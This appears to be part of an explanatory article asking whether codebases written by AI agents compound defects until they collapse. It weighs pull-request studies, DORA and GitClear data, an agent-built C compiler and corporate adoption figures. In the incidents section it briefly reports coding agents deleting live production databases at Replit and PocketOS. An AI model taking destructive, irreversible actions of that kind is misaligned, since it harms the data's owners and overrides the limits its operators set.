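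Studies of whole pull requests disagree too. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a verified fix within 30 days. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found agents no more likely than people to introduce bugs, but it identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "fail" in commit messages. *Who Finishes the Job?* deserves more weight because it had people and a language model check whether each later change repaired the earlier one.

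Its figures also give a rough estimate of how far these projects were from collapse, which begins when each repair adds an average of one new defect. In its full dataset, 4.5% of agents' pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days. If agents' repairs went wrong as often as their other changes, each repair would add about 0.05 new defects. Another 18% of the pull requests had a later fix to the same file that may have been unrelated. Counting all of these as failures raises the estimate only to 0.23 new defects per repair, or about 1.3 repairs for each original defect.

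This estimate leaves out defects that nobody noticed within a month. It is also an average over popular projects, so it can hide a few that are in serious trouble. Still, the typical project would have to be several times worse than estimated to be near collapse.

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks before and after 302,579 commits by AI tools in 6,299 projects. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue. Most issues concerned style or maintainability, and only about 0.5% of the commits introduced one that could make the program fail when it runs.

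Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The share was 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. If teams removed a constant fraction of the remaining issues each week, as in the earlier model of defects, the share should be much lower for the older issues. Teams apparently remove most issues early or not at all, although the older issues also came from earlier tools and different projects, which could affect the comparison.

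The AI tools removed slightly more maintainability issues than they added, but they added about 1.5 security issues for each one they removed. Most of these commits weren't attempts at repair, so the security ratio doesn't by itself show collapse. A tool that adds a feature can introduce a security issue without making any existing issue harder to fix. The study covered only AI tools' commits, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

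### Figures from companies that sell tools

Google, which sells AI coding tools and cloud services, runs DORA, a research programme that surveys software workers about how their teams deliver software. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* combines interviews with a worldwide survey from June and July 2025. In the survey, 95% of respondents used AI, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated.

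People who used AI more reported faster delivery and better code, but also more instability, meaning releases that fail or need unplanned repairs. RedMonk, an industry analyst firm, quotes DORA's full list of estimates, in which instability is the only clearly harmful effect. This could happen if a team writes better code on average but releases changes faster than it can test them. The survey can't confirm this explanation, since the same people reported both their use of AI and their results.

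Google Cloud explains that faster development exposes weaknesses elsewhere. Teams with loosely coupled systems and fast feedback benefited from AI, while teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes gained little or nothing. This fits the defect model, in which the safe speed of editing depends on how often an old defect spoils a new edit. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget that speed usually improves before stability does, so the instability may be temporary.

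However, the link between AI use and instability has persisted across several reports. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), DORA's 2024 report associated each 25% increase in AI use with 7.2% more instability, and DORA's 2026 analysis of the return on AI spending also found a link. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises the 2026 analysis as a warning that AI multiplies the problems of teams without good engineering practices. The article also says that productivity dips over the first one to three months, then rises.

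GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' work, reports much larger changes in the code. With GitKraken, another maker of developer tools, it analysed 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev reports these changes from the period before AI tools became common:

- Duplicated code rose by 81%.
- Moved code, a sign that developers are reorganising code for reuse, fell by 70%.
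- Changes to code that nobody had touched for a year fell by 74%.
- Code that hides errors instead of dealing with their cause rose by 47%.

GitClear's chief executive, Bill Harding, told LeadDev that duplication becomes painful once a team discovers five similar but different versions of the same thing. Short benchmarks would miss this delayed damage.

But the figures compare different years and have no control group. AI-assisted commits made up only a quarter of the total. If they alone caused the 81% rise and were of average size, they would have to contain more than four times as much duplication as earlier commits. Some developers probably used AI without leaving a trace, and the mix of projects may also have changed.

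The studies with matched controls found much less duplication than GitClear did. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* measured a 7% rise that could be chance, and Agarwal and colleagues found no clear change either. Both counted only longer repeated passages across the whole codebase, while GitClear counted repeats of five lines or more in code changes. A codebase can therefore gain many more small copies before those studies detect a difference.

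GitClear also tracks churn, which is code that developers rewrite soon after writing it. In *Gitclear's latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact*, Bowley cites GitClear's finding that only 20% of the lines developers modified in 2024 were more than a month old. GitClear's *AI Research Background* reported in January 2026 that heavy AI users produced nine times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much code that lasted. Heavy users therefore produced between 0.9 and 2.3 times as much churn per lasting line as non-users. GitClear attributes part of the difference in output to the kind of developer who uses AI heavily. Harding said in July 2026 that churn had grown only somewhat and that the rise in duplication was slowing.

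### A compiler that became hard to extend

The clearest account of an agent-written codebase reaching a limit is Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, from Anthropic in February 2026. Sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked for two weeks to write a compiler from scratch. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. Carlini designed the tests and working environment but let each agent choose its own tasks.

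The result was a compiler of about 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile a bootable version of Linux for three types of processor. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites and could build large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. Carlini estimated that the work would have cost much more to do by hand.

Near the end, however, the agents began to break existing features often when they added new ones. Carlini responded by automatically testing each commit and enforcing the tests more strictly. Even so, he only partly succeeded in removing the compiler's remaining weaknesses, and he reported that new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality". He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

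Carlini gave no counts for "frequently", so it is unclear whether this was collapse. Under strict tests, collapse also looks like a program that stops improving rather than one that gets worse, because the tests reject harmful edits before they enter the codebase.

The remaining work was also harder. One missing part had to produce code for an old processor mode within 32 kilobytes, and the agents' version was almost twice that size. An agent might have failed at this even in a perfectly organised compiler. To separate the effect of the task's difficulty from the effect of the codebase, somebody would have to give the same agents the same task in a sound codebase, as the experiments on inherited defects did.

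Better models quickly raised the limit. Claude Opus 4.5, released less than three months before Carlini's experiment, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. The experiment therefore shows where one generation of agents got stuck, but not that later agents would get stuck there too.

Carlini also assigned one agent to merge duplicated code and another to criticise the design. He could compare the compiler's output with that of GCC, the standard free compiler, which provided a trustworthy answer for almost any input. Most business software has no equivalent of GCC, so agents working on it might run into trouble sooner.

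Anthropic published the code, and Liu and colleagues counted 3,957 commits by Claude and nearly 500,000 added lines, five times the size Carlini gave for the compiler. Some of the difference may be tests and documentation, but it suggests that the agents rewrote a lot of code. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini considered the code reasonable but nowhere near expert quality, and warned that the compiler could not yet replace a real one.

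### Browsers and other large programs

Cursor's browser, FastRender, was a larger experiment, but there is less evidence about the result. Lin presented it as research into how far agents could get on projects that usually take human teams months. Its agents used on the order of a million tokens per line of code, compared with about 21,000 for the compiler.

A much smaller project soon showed that line count is a poor measure of progress. One engineer working with one agent built a basic browser renderer, the part that draws web pages, in three days and 20,000 lines. Willison called it very solid and moved up his expectations. He predicted that a small team using AI would build a production-grade browser by 2029, which implies that he considered neither program production-grade. The two programs had different features, so the comparison isn't exact. But a team that can get what it needs from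 a fiftieth of the code has far fewer places where an old error can spoil a new edit.

Other large projects had more to keep them working. The agents that moved Bun to another programming language could rely on tests that already existed. OpenAI's million-line internal product had regular users and routine clean-up, so neither project shows what happens when nobody checks the results.

### Incidents blamed on AI

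Press reports of AI failures often group different kinds of accident together. LeadDev lists a leak of access tokens at Moltbook alongside agents that deleted live databases at Replit and PocketOS. An agent can delete a database by running a command, even if the codebase has no defects. Such deletions are a reason to restrict what agents may do, but they aren't evidence that errors in code compound.

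Liu and colleagues traced several ordinary bugs to the commits that introduced them. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a call that used an undefined variable, so the program failed whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later by removing the variable. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant without defining it, and a maintainer added the definition about three weeks later. In a Microsoft data tool, Copilot inserted a user-supplied name directly into a database query, which could let an attacker run commands on the database. That code remained for several weeks.

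In these cases, errors got past review even in well-known projects, but small repairs removed them, which is the opposite of collapse. An incident would be evidence of compounding if an earlier error had caused the new one, or if several attempted repairs had each broken something else.

Incidents will also involve AI more often because AI writes more code. If AI writes 90% of a company's changes and is as reliable as the staff, it will still write 90% of the changes that cause an outage. To show that AI made outages more common, a company would have to compare failures per change, or total failures before and after it adopted AI, allowing for growth in its services.

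### Products that keep shipping

Many companies now rely heavily on AI-written code and are still operating. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. Xia and Miller cite Google's statement that AI produces 75% of its new code, and Microsoft's figure of close to 30%. All three companies sell AI coding tools, and each counts the share of code in its own way.

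InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that AI helped Spotify more than double the number of changes it merges each month. In response, Spotify reviewed its quality controls, changed how it tests and monitors its software, expanded its capacity to undo releases, and automated more of its maintenance. Spotify's main business is music, so it has less reason to advertise coding tools than a company that mainly sells them.

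These companies are good evidence against the strongest form of the argument, that a codebase must collapse once agents write most of it. Anthropic's agents and engineers were merging more than 30,000 changes a day in September, far more edits than any benchmark has tested. If collapse were unavoidable after a few thousand edits, the company should have struggled to release anything. The evidence is weaker for codebases that lack Anthropic's resources, which include its own models, extensive automated tests, and engineers who direct and review the work.

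A company that keeps shipping may still have many defects in its code. Suppose it makes 30,000 changes a day, 1% of them contain an error that checks miss, and each error takes a week on average to remove. The company would introduce 300 errors a day and have about 2,100 in its code at any time. If most of them affected rarely used features, customers might notice only a few. The company could keep releasing new products while its engineers and agents made hundreds of repairs a day.

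A product can also survive because its owner undoes bad releases, replaces the worst parts or pays people to work around them. Customers may tolerate faults if they depend on the product or the alternatives are no better. Outsiders cannot use the share of code written by AI to distinguish a healthy codebase from one that is expensive to maintain. They would need to know how many defects it has and how much it costs to repair them.

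### How many projects fail

HumanLayer archived its agent-written system, but stories of abandoned projects don't show how often agents' codebases become unrepairable. Suppose agents do most of the work on 100,000 projects. If 1% become unrepairable, those 1,000 failures are more than enough to fill conference talks and forums with true stories. Readers may see much the same stories if half become unrepairable.

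People also abandon software for reasons unrelated to its code, such as losing interest, running out of money or finding a better product. Agents make this more common by making projects easier to start and replace, so a rise in abandoned projects wouldn't by itself show that more codebases had become unrepairable.

The large studies can't supply the missing number either, because they tend to select projects that are still active. Xia and Miller began with 2,860 projects and excluded 2,631 that lacked sustained activity by agents. They required, among other things, at least ten commits a month over the previous six months. That rule would exclude a project whose team had given up on the code half a year earlier, which is the kind of project the argument predicts.

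To measure how common collapse is, researchers would need to select projects when agents make their first edit and follow all of them, including those that are later abandoned. They would also need a comparison group of similar projects written by people, because people abandon many projects too. For each abandoned project, they could then ask a capable agent to fix a set of known bugs and count how many defects its repairs removed and how many they added.
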